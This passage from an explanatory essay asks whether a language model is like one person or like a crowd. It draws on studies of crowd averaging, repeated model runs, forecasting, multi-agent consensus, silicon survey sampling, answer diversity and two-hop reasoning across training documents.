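Trott concludes that GPT-4 reflects the wisdom of a small crowd of between 2 and 11 people. The lower figure is too high, because if two people are enough to beat GPT-4, it matches fewer than two, and on the relatedness task it scored only slightly higher than the average person. The upper figure is uncertain because Trott had 142 usable participants for 17 lists of positive and negative words, or about eight per list, so he could test groups of 11 only on the few lists that had more raters. The results also depended on the measure of correlation. With another common measure, one person was enough to match GPT-4 on relatedness, and no group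 was large enough to beat it on positive and negative words.

Trott also combined GPT-4's ratings with people's, counting GPT-4 either as one more participant or as equal in weight to all the people together. Both methods usually did better than small groups of people alone. But on the concreteness task, giving GPT-4 half the weight became less effective once the group had more than six people. The best weight for GPT-4 therefore depended on the task and the number of people.

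### Why a hundred judges can be worth two

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors scatter. If the errors are independent, the average of n judges' estimates has an error variance of σ²/n, so averaging ten judges gives a tenth of the error variance of one.

People who read the same newspapers or use the same rule of thumb tend to make similar errors, though. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. To find out how many independent judges would do equally well, we set this equal to σ²/m and solve for m:

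m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. However many judges we add, m never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 here. Even with r = 0.1, no crowd is worth more than ten independent judges.

The formula assumes that the errors scatter around the truth. If every judge tends to guess 20% too high, so will their average, however many judges there are. Van Dolder and van den Assem give an example from a Dutch casino chain, which invited visitors to guess how many objects were in a giant champagne glass. In 2015 the glass held 22,186 casino chips. The average of 407,622 guesses (a geometric mean, which very high guesses distort less) was 41,278, which is 86% too high and no better than a typical single guess. In the two previous years, the average was closer than 90% and 84% of the guesses.

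Trott's method can't detect a bias of this kind in people. It treats earlier raters' answers as correct, so any bias they share with the new raters counts as accuracy. This is reasonable for a question like how positive a word is, where researchers want to know the typical speaker's reaction, but it would be a poor way to score guesses of an ox's weight.

### Asking again, asking someone else, running the model again

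We can get a second estimate by asking the same person again, asking another person, or running the model again. The casino data show how much the first two help, because about 60,000 visitors a year guessed more than once.

Van Dolder and van den Assem split each guess's error into a bias that all visitors share, each visitor's personal bias, and random noise that changes from one guess to the next. Averaging one person's guesses reduces only the noise, while averaging different people's guesses also reduces the personal biases. Neither method reduces the shared bias.

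After removing the effect of people improving with practice, they found that personal bias varied about twice as much as noise. Leaving aside the shared bias, the errors in two guesses by the same person therefore have a correlation of 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. According to the formula, ten guesses by one person should be worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.67), or about 1.4 people. The casino data gave 1.43 to 1.49. Even an unlimited number of guesses by one person would be worth only about 1.5 people.

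A reader survey reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* gives similar evidence, although it had only one question. Nearly 7,000 people guessed the distance from Paris to Moscow and then guessed again. Their first guesses were typically off by 918 km. Averaging each person's two guesses changed this error to 916 km or 940 km, depending on the kind of average. Averaging the guesses of two different people reduced it to 714 km.

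Waiting between guesses helps because it makes a person's second guess less dependent on the first. The correlation between casino visitors' first two guesses was over 0.8 when they entered both together, and around 0.5 when they entered them several weeks apart. One likely reason is that people forget their first guess and approach the question afresh. Separate runs of a model have no memory of each other, but they share the same weights and therefore the same biases, which waiting does not change.

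Experiments seem to disagree about how useful repeated runs are. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. They compared the median of 30 runs with the single answer each model gave at temperature 0, and measured error as a fraction of the true number.

| | Error of one answer at temperature 0 | Error of the median |
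|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.55 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Human participants | not applicable | 0.57 |

Llama's median was about as accurate as the median of a human crowd. But most of its improvement came from getting rid of absurd answers, since its single answers were off by more than six times the true number on average. GPT-4 made fewer wild guesses and gained almost nothing from taking the median. Its median was off by as much as the true number on average, which is no better than answering zero to every question. In another test, the models predicted Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each state in the 2024 presidential election. The median forecasts were the most accurate but still favoured the Democrats overall.

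Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, found that running one model many times at different temperatures barely improved its estimates, while taking the median of one answer from each of three models helped much more. The models estimated weights or prices from photographs of people, objects and products. For one photograph, two models guessed too low a weight and the third guessed too high, so their errors partly cancelled. The models had to reply with only a number, whereas those in the marble study reasoned step by step first. This may explain why the two studies' results differ, since runs that reason differently have more noise to average out.

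Both results suggest that running a model repeatedly is more like asking one person to guess again than like asking a crowd. Chuang and colleagues make the same comparison and say that a single model is not a true crowd.

Repetition is even less of a safeguard for yes-or-no questions. If the model says "yes" to the question about eggs and heart disease with a probability of 0.7, the majority answer across 11 runs will be "yes" about 92% of the time. Using the majority answer therefore raises accuracy from 70% to about 92% if the true answer is yes, but lowers it from 30% to about 8% if the true answer is no. A vote among runs makes the model's more likely answer come up more consistently, whether or not that answer is correct. A vote among people can do this too, but we can look for people who lean another way.

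### Twelve models and 925 forecasters

Forecasting is a harder test than estimating marbles, because nobody could have written down the answer before the model was trained. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) had twelve models answer 31 yes-or-no questions from a public tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The questions included ones about wars, interest rates and literary prizes. They ran each model three times per question, took the median of all the forecasts, and compared it with the median forecast of the tournament's 925 human forecasters.

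Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The models' median forecast scored 0.20 and the people's scored 0.19, but the difference was not statistically significant.

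The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two crowds were equally good. In a further test, Schoenegger and colleagues could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08, which is more than the 0.05 gap between the models' median and a forecaster who always says 50%.

We can also learn little from the result about the value of a crowd of models, because GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than either crowd. That could be luck, since the difference was not significant and GPT-4 had failed to beat the 50% forecaster in an earlier tournament. The twelve models were also not very independent. They included, for example, GPT-4 with and without web search and two versions of Google's PaLM 2. They also shared a bias towards "yes". Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened.

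People's forecasts still contained information that the models' forecasts lacked. When Schoenegger and colleagues showed the models the median human forecast, GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15 (lower is better). Averaging the models' forecasts with the people's was more accurate than letting the models revise their own.

Newer models have replaced the twelve in the study, so we can't tell from those twelve models' scores how today's models compare with a human forecasting crowd. A better score would not settle what we should compare a model to, as the final part of this section explains.

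### Copies that agree too often

The judges discussed so far answered separately, but members of a committee also talk to each other. Many developers now build systems in which several copies of a model discuss a problem before they answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, September 2026) tested whether such groups behave like groups of people.

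Shao used records of 100 online groups that had discussed the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. Each member had given an answer before the discussion. For every member, Shao created an agent from the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and gave it that person's initial answer as its starting belief. The agents then discussed the task in two modes, an ordinary chat mode and one in which the model reasons at length before it replies.

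In another version, Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern". The logic stayed the same, but the model could no longer use the textbook answer.

| Group | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on a wrong answer | Did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11% | 13% | 76% |
| Agents, chat mode | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Agents, reasoning mode | 84% | 12% | 4% |
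| Agents, chat mode, new words | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| Agents, reasoning mode, new words | 25% | 74% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates how much people disagreed, because about a fifth of them never posted a message and their old answers count against agreement. Nearly all the agents posted. A fairer comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person took part. Of these, 51% ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the matching agent groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, but another, based on the answers people submitted, gave almost the same gap.

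The last row matters most for anyone who wants to use such a group as a committee. In reasoning mode, the agents agreed almost every time, and three times out of four they agreed on a wrong answer. Their unanimity was therefore very weak evidence that they were right, whereas we take a human committee's unanimity as evidence because its members could easily have disagreed.

A control experiment on the original cards suggests that the agents agreed for different reasons in the two modes. When Shao stopped the agents from seeing each other's messages, the share of chat-mode groups that fully agreed fell from 87% to 31%, so these agents had mostly been persuading or following one another. Discussion produced more correct agreement, but it also raised wrong agreement from about 5% of groups to 32%, which made agreement a less reliable sign of a right answer. In reasoning mode, 91% of the groups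 agreed even with the messages hidden, because each copy reached the same answer by itself. Only 17% of the reasoning-mode agents kept the belief Shao had assigned to them throughout the discussion.

The discussion therefore added little in reasoning mode, and asking five copies was close to asking one copy five times. Groups built from different companies' models may produce more useful disagreement, as the photograph study suggests, but Shao didn't try mixed groups. A second family of models, Qwen, also agreed more than people did, but each group was again made up of copies of one model.

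These results come from a single reasoning task. In a small follow-up, five groups of students discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents moved towards agreement less than the students did. So copies of a model don't always agree too much, and the problem may depend on whether the question has a correct answer.

A group can settle on the wrong answer even when most of its members start with the right one. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (September 2026), Fukushima had 32 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, exchange messages about whether claims on climate were true. When three quarters of the copies started with the correct answer, the correct side won only 28 to 45% of the time. The wording of a claim pushed every copy towards the same answer before it had read any messages. When Fukushima reversed the wording,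 the copies still leaned towards agreeing with the claim, whether it was true or false. Fukushima did not find this bias in a model with 70 billion parameters. In the small model, it worked like the casino visitors' shared bias, which adding more members could not correct.

### As accurate as ten people

In Trott's study, GPT-4 judged the positivity of words about as accurately as a panel of up to ten people. But about a fifth of the participants did at least as well as GPT-4 on their own, so one person who is good at judging words can also be roughly as accurate as a panel. Matching a panel's accuracy therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 should be compared to several people rather than one.

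One expert can be as accurate as a group. If ten judges make independent errors with variance σ², the error of their average estimate has variance σ²/10. A single expert whose errors have a tenth of the usual variance would get the same score. Calling a model "worth ten people" therefore describes its performance, as horsepower describes an engine's, and doesn't show that the model is like ten people rather than one.

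Those who favor comparing a model to many people can reply, as they did to the argument from many teachers, that an expert thinks about what she has taken in, while a model gives something close to the average of what it has taken in. This may be true, but the model's accuracy is no evidence for it. To find out, we would need to look at the kind of mistakes the model makes.

Words that divide people would make a good test of whether a model's ratings are like one person's or like the average of many. Suppose half the raters find a word very negative and give it a 1, while the other half find it very positive and give it a 7. The average is 4, but a person who reports her own reaction will answer 1 or 7. If a model gives many such words a 4, its ratings are like the average. Researchers would have to ask for the model's own reaction, because a person trying to predict the average could also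 answer 4.

Even if a model passed this test, we could not excuse its contradictions as we excuse disagreement among the members of a crowd. A forecaster as accurate as a large crowd would still be inconsistent if, like the single doctor in the egg case, she gave opposite answers within an hour without learning anything new.

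## A model answering an opinion survey

Opinion surveys ask questions with no correct answer, so we can't use accuracy to judge whether a model's answers are more like one person's or many people's. We can learn more from how its answers vary when the same question is repeated. Suppose 60% of a city's residents favour a toll on cars and 40% oppose it. One resident with a settled view will give the same answer whenever a pollster calls, and so will a newspaper that sums up the majority view. The residents as a group will split 60 to 40.

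A model that favours the toll in 60 of 100 conversations matches the residents, but so does one person who has no view and answers at random with a 60% chance of saying "in favour". A pollster can distinguish these cases by asking the question twice in each interview.

| Who answers | "In favour" in 100 interviews | Chance that two answers in one interview match |
|---|---|---|
| One resident with a settled view | 0 or 100 | 100% |
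| A summary of the majority view | 100 | 100% |
| One person answering at random | about 60 | 52% |
| 100 residents with settled views | about 60 | 100% |

The random answerer gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Real residents sometimes change their minds, so they would repeat their answers less than 100% of the time. But if they have opinions at all, one person's answers will differ less when she is asked again (*within-person variation*) than different people's answers differ from each other (*between-person variation*). As in the proposed syllogism test, we can treat each conversation with a model, or each respondent it simulates, as a person.

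In a population, answers to different questions are also correlated. Suppose 60% of residents favour a new cycle lane, with 55% favouring both the lane and the toll, 35% opposing both and 10% favouring only one. A model that drew each answer independently would favour both in 36% of conversations, oppose both in 16% and favour only one in 48%. It would match the 60–40 split on each question, but mixed views would be almost five times as common as they are among the residents.

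### Silicon sampling

Lisa Argyle and colleagues named the practice of using a model in place of survey respondents *silicon sampling*, in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They wanted to estimate how groups of Americans vote from the text that GPT-3 produced. Asking GPT-3 directly would give too much weight to the kinds of people who write online, so they broke the estimate into two parts:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

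Here V is a vote and B is a backstory, a short first-person description of someone's age, race, party and so on. The first factor, the chance of a vote given a backstory, came from GPT-3. The second factor is how common each backstory is, and it came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of a representative sample of voters.

For example, suppose people under 50 are half of the voters but write 80% of the text, and 60% of them support a candidate, compared with 30% of older people. A model that weighted people by how much they wrote would estimate her support at 54%. Weighting each age group by its share of voters gives 45%. This correction works only if the model estimates each group's support accurately.

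Silicon sampling treats each prompted conversation as one respondent and the model as the population they come from. Tests of the method therefore also test the comparison of a model to many people. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) estimates an effective number of respondents for each model. Like Trott's "number needed to beat", this measures how much we can learn about people from a model's answers, and a model could score well without answering as people do.

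Many tests have found that models' survey answers vary less than people's. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of generating silicon samples (sets of survey answers produced by a language model) on 27 questions from the World Values Survey. It reported that such samples always understate how much human opinions vary.

### What "one" thinks

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, looked for this problem inside narrow social groups. They sorted respondents to the 2020 ANES into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, such as Hispanic Catholic men with a graduate degree. They told GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 to answer as a member of each group, and asked one question about abortion and one about unauthorized immigrants. They read off the probability the model assigned to each option instead of sampling answers.

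The table shows the share of groups in which one answer took more than 95% of the total.

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| ANES respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | nearly 100% |

The human figures are probably too high, because the survey's 6,475 respondents averaged only about 16 per group, and a group with one respondent always counts as unanimous. The true gap between people and models is therefore probably wider than the table shows, and Llama 70B may not have matched people on abortion after all. The smallest Llama, with 8 billion parameters, gave more varied but less accurate answers.

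The study's title refers to Martin Heidegger's term *das Man*, often translated as "the They", for the anonymous public whose opinions people adopt without reflection. The philosopher formed the noun from the German pronoun "man", the impersonal "one" in "one doesn't say such things". Li and colleagues argue that a model asked to speak as a Hispanic Catholic man reproduces what "one" thinks in that group, whereas an actual member has his own views. In List's terms, the model presents an aggregate belief, the majority view, as if it were an individual's own.

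They attribute this to what training rewards. If a model says "in favour" with probability q, its chance of matching a random resident of our city is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). Copying the 60–40 split matches 52% of the time, while always saying "in favour" matches 60% of the time. A model rewarded for matches should therefore always give the majority's answer.

This explanation does not fit ordinary pre-training, which uses a different score. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. In our city, a model that gives "in favour" a probability of 60% has an average penalty of 0.67. One that gives it 99% has an average penalty of 1.85, because it gives only 1% to the answer of the other 40% of residents. Pre-training therefore favours copying the split. The explanation fits post-training better, because post-training often rewards a single preferred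 answer.

Li and colleagues also found that the models' answers for broad groups did not match their combined answers for the smaller groups within them. In a real survey, the answers of women of every race, education level and religion together make up the answers of women. When GPT-4 and Llama 405B answered for broad groups, their main answer was that abortion should always be a woman's choice. When Li and colleagues built the same population from personas that also specified religion, the main answer became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger.

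A system that reports majorities can produce such a mismatch even if it has exact information about every group's opinions. Suppose a city has three equally large districts, two where 55% favour the toll and one where only 10% do. Overall, 40% of residents favour it. Asked whether most people favour the toll, the system will answer no for the city as a whole but yes for two of the three districts. The models may also have relied on a stereotype of religious people. In either case, their simulated respondents were not members of one population.

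### Predicting particular people

Some researchers use silicon samples to predict what a specific person will say, based on a detailed description of her. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared such predictions with a rule that ignores who is answering and predicts the average of other people's answers to the question. The rule was more accurate in all four sets of survey and experimental data they tested, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on scales of 0 to 100.

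In one of the four datasets, Twin-2K-500, a model predicted people's answers 89% as accurately as those people reproduced them some weeks later. The simple rule scored 93% on the same measure. A high score can therefore come from information about which questions generally get high answers, without any information about the person.

Ahn and colleagues then looked only at how far each person's answer was from the average. The models' predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in these differences. Randomness in people's answers only partly explains why these figures are so low. When 2,058 people in Twin-2K-500 answered some of the questions a second time, typically about four weeks later, about 61% of the variation was stable.

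Of the 61 percentage points that were stable, 55 were specific to the question and 6 reflected a general tendency to give higher or lower answers. A question-specific difference might be that someone likes jazz more than most people do, or cilantro less. People's own earlier answers captured 58% of the question-specific part, and the model captured about 10%. Missing facts in the model's description of each person can explain at most part of this gap, because a standard statistical method that used the same background records predicted the differences almost three times as well. However, that method could also learn from other participants' answers to each question.

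None of this refutes the comparison with many people, since a hundred strangers would also be poor substitutes for a hundred particular respondents. The spread of the answers is more relevant. In three of the four datasets, the standard deviation of the models' answers to a typical question was only 49 to 63% of that of people's answers.

Training a model on human answers can widen the spread of its answers without making the individuals it simulates more realistic. When other researchers trained GPT-4.1 on survey participants' earlier answers, its spread rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it captured less than half as much of the question-specific differences between people as it had before. Shuffling the answers to each question among the participants would have a similar effect, since the spread would stay the same but the answers would no longer be matched to the people who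 gave them.

### Twenty runs and 105 models

When a model is run repeatedly without being given descriptions of different respondents, its answers often barely vary. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, studied how the words "even" and "only" affect what readers infer about someone's ability. For example, "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is probably not a good baker. They had 108 people rate the ability of the person in such sentences from 1 to 5, and ran Llama 3.3 70B on the same 60 sentences 20 times for each of four layouts of the rating scale.

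People's ratings averaged 4.31 for sentences with "only" and 2.07 for those with "even". The model gave every sentence with "only" the maximum rating of 5 in every run, and its ratings for those with "even" averaged 1.41, so the gap was in the same direction but larger. Brousse and Radpour conclude that differences between runs are noise around one fixed judgment, while differences between people reflect how each of them interprets the sentence. Their evidence supports this for one model and one task, but the numerical estimates in the marble study varied far more from run to run.

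Different models can give very similar answers, though they may still vary more than repeated runs of one model. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a cheese, and to pick any English word. He put each question to most of the models eight times. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked for any word.

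For comparison, Parikh used published records of how American undergraduates answered around 2004 when asked to name members of a category. Full records were available for 14 of his categories. He counted only each person's first answer and gave each model one vote for its most frequent answer.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share taken by the most common answer | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of different answers | 2.2 | 8.9 |

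The effective number gives little weight to rare answers. Ten equally popular answers count as ten, but one dominant answer and nine rare ones count as little more than one. By this measure, the people's answers were about four times as varied as the models'.

Parikh warns that this is not a matched experiment. The students listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave one word, and the categories with human records tend to have an obvious best example. Students at American universities are a narrow group, though, and a wider population would probably vary more. The difference in procedure may explain part of the gap, but it is harder to see how it could explain why 14% of people named "orange" as their first fruit when only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange".

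In one category the pattern reversed, and the students' answers were more alike than the models'. Asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others. Where people live affects their answers, and in this case living in the same country made the students' answers more alike.

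The models were not simply sampling words from their training text either. "Carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers, although "potato" is more common in English. If the models had chosen answers in proportion to how common the words are, the leading answer would have averaged 12% of the total instead of the 63% Parikh observed.

A few models gave unusual answers consistently. Claude Fable 5 chose gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs, while most models chose cheddar and apple. We would expect this pattern from one person with settled, slightly uncommon preferences.

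### Asking each simulated person twice

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared variation within and between simulated people. In an earlier experiment, people had twice picked the colour they most associated with each of a set of words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". A person's two choices usually differed less than the choices of two different people. Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 people with each of ten small models and asked each simulated person to pick a colour twice for every word. To create the people, they described a person's race, home town, job and so on, put unrelated text before the question, or raised the temperature.

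For each person, they compared the distance between her two colours with the typical distance between different people's colours. The average gap, after a fixed rescaling, was 15.82 for the human participants, and no model reached this figure. Unrelated or scrambled text raised the models' scores more than descriptions of people did.

A high score on this measure would not have shown that a model contained distinct people, because the measure counts gaps in either direction. If every simulated person picked red or blue at random each time, half would pick the same colour twice and half would pick different ones. The score would be as high as if half always chose red and half always chose blue. The low scores are more informative, because a model containing people with stable and very different associations would have scored high.

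A second task deals better with random answers. Murthy and colleagues asked the models questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, then used a statistical method to find groups of respondents who thought about a subject in the same way. For human participants, the estimated probability of more than one group averaged 43% for animals and 69% for American politicians. It was much lower for most of the models, and it generally did not rise for politicians. The models' answers did vary, but not in a way that divided the simulated people into groups. Two simulated people agreed no more often than two real people, who agreed about half the time.

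Murthy and colleagues also tested the effect of *alignment training*, the part of post-training that uses people's or AI systems' preferences between responses. They compared five pairs of models, one in each pair with this training and one without. Models with alignment training were generally less diverse on both tasks, with exceptions among the Gemma models. All ten models had about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Most of the models without alignment training had already learned to follow instructions, so these comparisons do not measure the effect of post-training as a whole.

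### Sampling at temperature 1

Defenders of the comparison with many people can object that most of these studies used the wrong kind of model. If pre-training has taught a base model how often people write each answer, sampling at temperature 1 should produce minority answers as often as people wrote them. At that temperature, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so an answer with a learned probability of 40% comes up in about 40% of runs. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely answer, so minority answers never appear.

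Even then, the split would match the one in the text. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes between estimating how often something appears in text, estimating how often it happens, and predicting the best response. A coin lands heads half the time, but the word "heads" may follow "the coin landed on" more or less often than that. Similarly, people who write about tolls may be split differently from the city's residents.

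The objection fails for assistants because temperature was not the problem. Brousse and Radpour sampled at temperature 1, and Li and colleagues read the probabilities directly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o different personas and asked it survey questions, 50 times for each combination of persona and question. At temperature 1, it gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the combinations.

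They also told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, but it answered A in all 200 runs. On some tests of this kind, the natural logarithm of the odds between the model's first and second choices was above 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. The temperature setting divides this logarithm. Odds of 70 to 30 have a logarithm of 0.85, so producing that split would require a temperature of about 17, and users can set the temperature no higher than 2.

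Base models matched target distributions better than their post-trained versions did. Jang and colleagues gave five target distributions to three base models and their post-trained versions, and measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. In our city, for example, always answering "in favour" would give an error of 0.40.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
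|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

More training alone did not cause the difference. A version of the Qwen base model trained on trillions more tokens, mainly for programming, had an error of 0.17. In another family, OLMo-2, the error rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. But the base models were not reliable either, and all three failed both targets with an uneven split among five options.

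Parikh found a similar change in open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer among the 105 models 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after the first stage of post-training, which used worked examples, and later stages hardly changed it. Some of the rise reflects the model learning to answer questions, since a base model may continue the text in some other way. But when Parikh compared the probabilities of the leading candidates in each category, the base model already ranked the most common answer first in 68% of categories, the same share as after the first stage. Post-training appears to have made the model's likeliest answers even more likely, rather than replacing them with new ones.

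Ahn and colleagues found a human amount of spread in only one survey dataset, the ANES, where the spread of the predictions was 99% of people's. Those predictions came from GPT-3, a base model, in the original work on silicon sampling. This also hints that using a base model matters, but the result covers only four questions about political attitudes, and the choice of questions may explain it equally well.

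The spread of base models' answers gives some support for comparing them with a population. The comparison could also account for correlations between people's opinions if the model infers the author from earlier answers, as in the tennis example. A base model that does this should favour both the toll and the cycle lane in about 55% of conversations, compared with 36% for one that draws its answers separately.

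Assistants fit the comparison much less well. They usually repeat one answer, which is consistent with both a person's settled view and a summary of the majority view. They still retain some information about differences between people. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the wording of the question from one persona to the next, the error on survey questions fell from 0.46 to 0.36, and the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans moved closer to the real one. But much of the new variety came from those changes in order and wording, so it is poor evidence that each simulated person had their own view.

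### Describing a population without being one

Assistants predict survey results more accurately when asked about the population than when asked to answer as individual members of it. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o estimate, in a single answer, what share of Americans would choose each option. The error was 0.22, less than half the error from asking 100 personas one by one.

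A pollster may also know that 60% of residents favour the toll while opposing it herself, and being able to report the split doesn't make her comparable to many people. Likewise, an assistant's estimate is evidence that it has information about many people, but it isn't a reason to compare the assistant to many people.

The mistakes in such estimates also look more like a pollster's than a population's. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* tested whether models' estimates obey the law of total probability, which requires the figure for a whole population to equal the average of the figures for its parts, weighted by their size. The researchers divided populations into smaller and smaller groups by repeated halving, asked leading models about each group, and combined the answers. The combined estimates often differed from the models' direct estimates for the whole population. Those built from small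 groups were often closer to human data, a pattern the researchers call the "macro fallacy".

This is compatible with the finding by Jang and colleagues that one direct estimate beats a hundred personas, if the difference comes from whether the model gives a percentage or a single answer for each group. A single answer on a district's behalf discards the minority that an estimate of 55% in favour of the toll would preserve, and adding up many such answers cannot recover it.

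A real population can't break the law of total probability, because its members are the same people however a pollster groups them, but one person who estimates each figure separately easily can. If an assistant says that 60% of a city favours a toll but gives figures for the city's districts that average 45%, we should treat this as one estimator's inconsistency and ask it to reconcile the numbers, as we would ask a pollster.

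## An answer assembled from many people's writings

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a connection between two groups of medical papers. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Together the papers suggested that fish oil might help these patients. But the two groups hardly ever cited each other, and none of the papers had drawn this conclusion. A small clinical trial published three years later found that fish oil did help some patients.

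It is hard to say who knew, before 1986, that fish oil was worth trying. All the evidence for it was in the library, but a survey of the authors would not have turned up the idea, because nobody held that opinion.

Logicians call this *distributed knowledge*. A group has distributed knowledge of a statement if the statement follows from its members' combined knowledge. Suppose Anna knows that the 8:15 train isn't running (p), and Ben knows that if the 8:15 isn't running, this morning's speaker will be late (if p, then q). Neither of them knows that the speaker will be late (q), but together they have distributed knowledge of it. They could work out q by talking to each other, but it is not a group belief of any of List's kinds, since neither believes q and they have not adopted it as a joint view. Swanson's case fits the definition only loosely, because the papers made his conclusion plausible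 without proving it.

If Clara hears what Anna and Ben each know, she can work out that the speaker will be late, but she may not. People often fail to connect things they know. A woman may know that her brother lands on Friday and that no trains run on Friday, and still plan to fetch him by train. A language model trained on Anna's and Ben's writings is in Clara's position, because both texts have shaped the same weights. If it only tallied what authors say, it would never conclude that the speaker will be late, because nobody wrote that. So we need to know whether models can combine such facts.

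### Joining facts from separate documents

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 further on statements about distances, for example that "City 50337" is 16,900 km from Sydney. The label stood for Paris, but none of the documents contained this fact, and every known city in the statements was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. They hid five cities, with about 5,000 statements for each. When asked which city a label stood for, the trained models answered correctly 56% of the time, and GPT-4 did better.

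The models did much worse when up to 200 of the statements were in the prompt rather than in the training data and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. This suggests they had worked out the cities during training, not when asked. In another task, each training document showed the result of one coin flip. At a 90% confidence level, it takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. From the probabilities the models gave, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4, although the models' answers were often wrong.

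So a model can learn something that none of its training documents contains. But the model had help that Swanson lacked, because every statement about Paris carried the same label, which showed that the statements belonged together.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested a case closer to Anna and Ben's. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Answering a question such as which city Russ's spouse was born in requires combining the two facts. For 450 of the 693 pairs, they included the combined question and its answer in the training text, so that the models could learn this type of inference. They then tested the models on the other 243 pairs. The models remembered the individual facts almost perfectly. They did well on the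 combined questions when they could reason in writing first, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Models did better than chance at combining two facts when both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, and also when one of the facts was real. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked it who had created a given person's favourite language. Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It would therefore have scored about 65% if it had always combined the facts it could recall, but it scored about 20%.

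Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to find out why models often fail to combine a newly learned fact with another fact. For example, a model that has learned that a woman is now a citizen of Japan answers correctly when asked for her citizenship, but when asked who her country's head of state is, it often names the one from her old country. The models recalled at least 97% of the new facts and at least 86% of the facts needed for the second step. A perfect reasoner with the same recall would have answered at least 83% of the combined questions correctly, but the models answered only 30% correctly.

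| Facts the model had to join | Correct without written reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts from separate documents | no better than chance | Balesni and colleagues |
| One invented fact and one real one | about 20% | Balesni and colleagues |
| One newly changed fact and one older one | 30% | Shi |
| Two facts from the model's original training | 51 to 54% | Shi |

The studies used different questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last figure may also overstate how well the model combines information, because a document in the original training text may already have stated the combined answer, leaving the model only to reproduce it.

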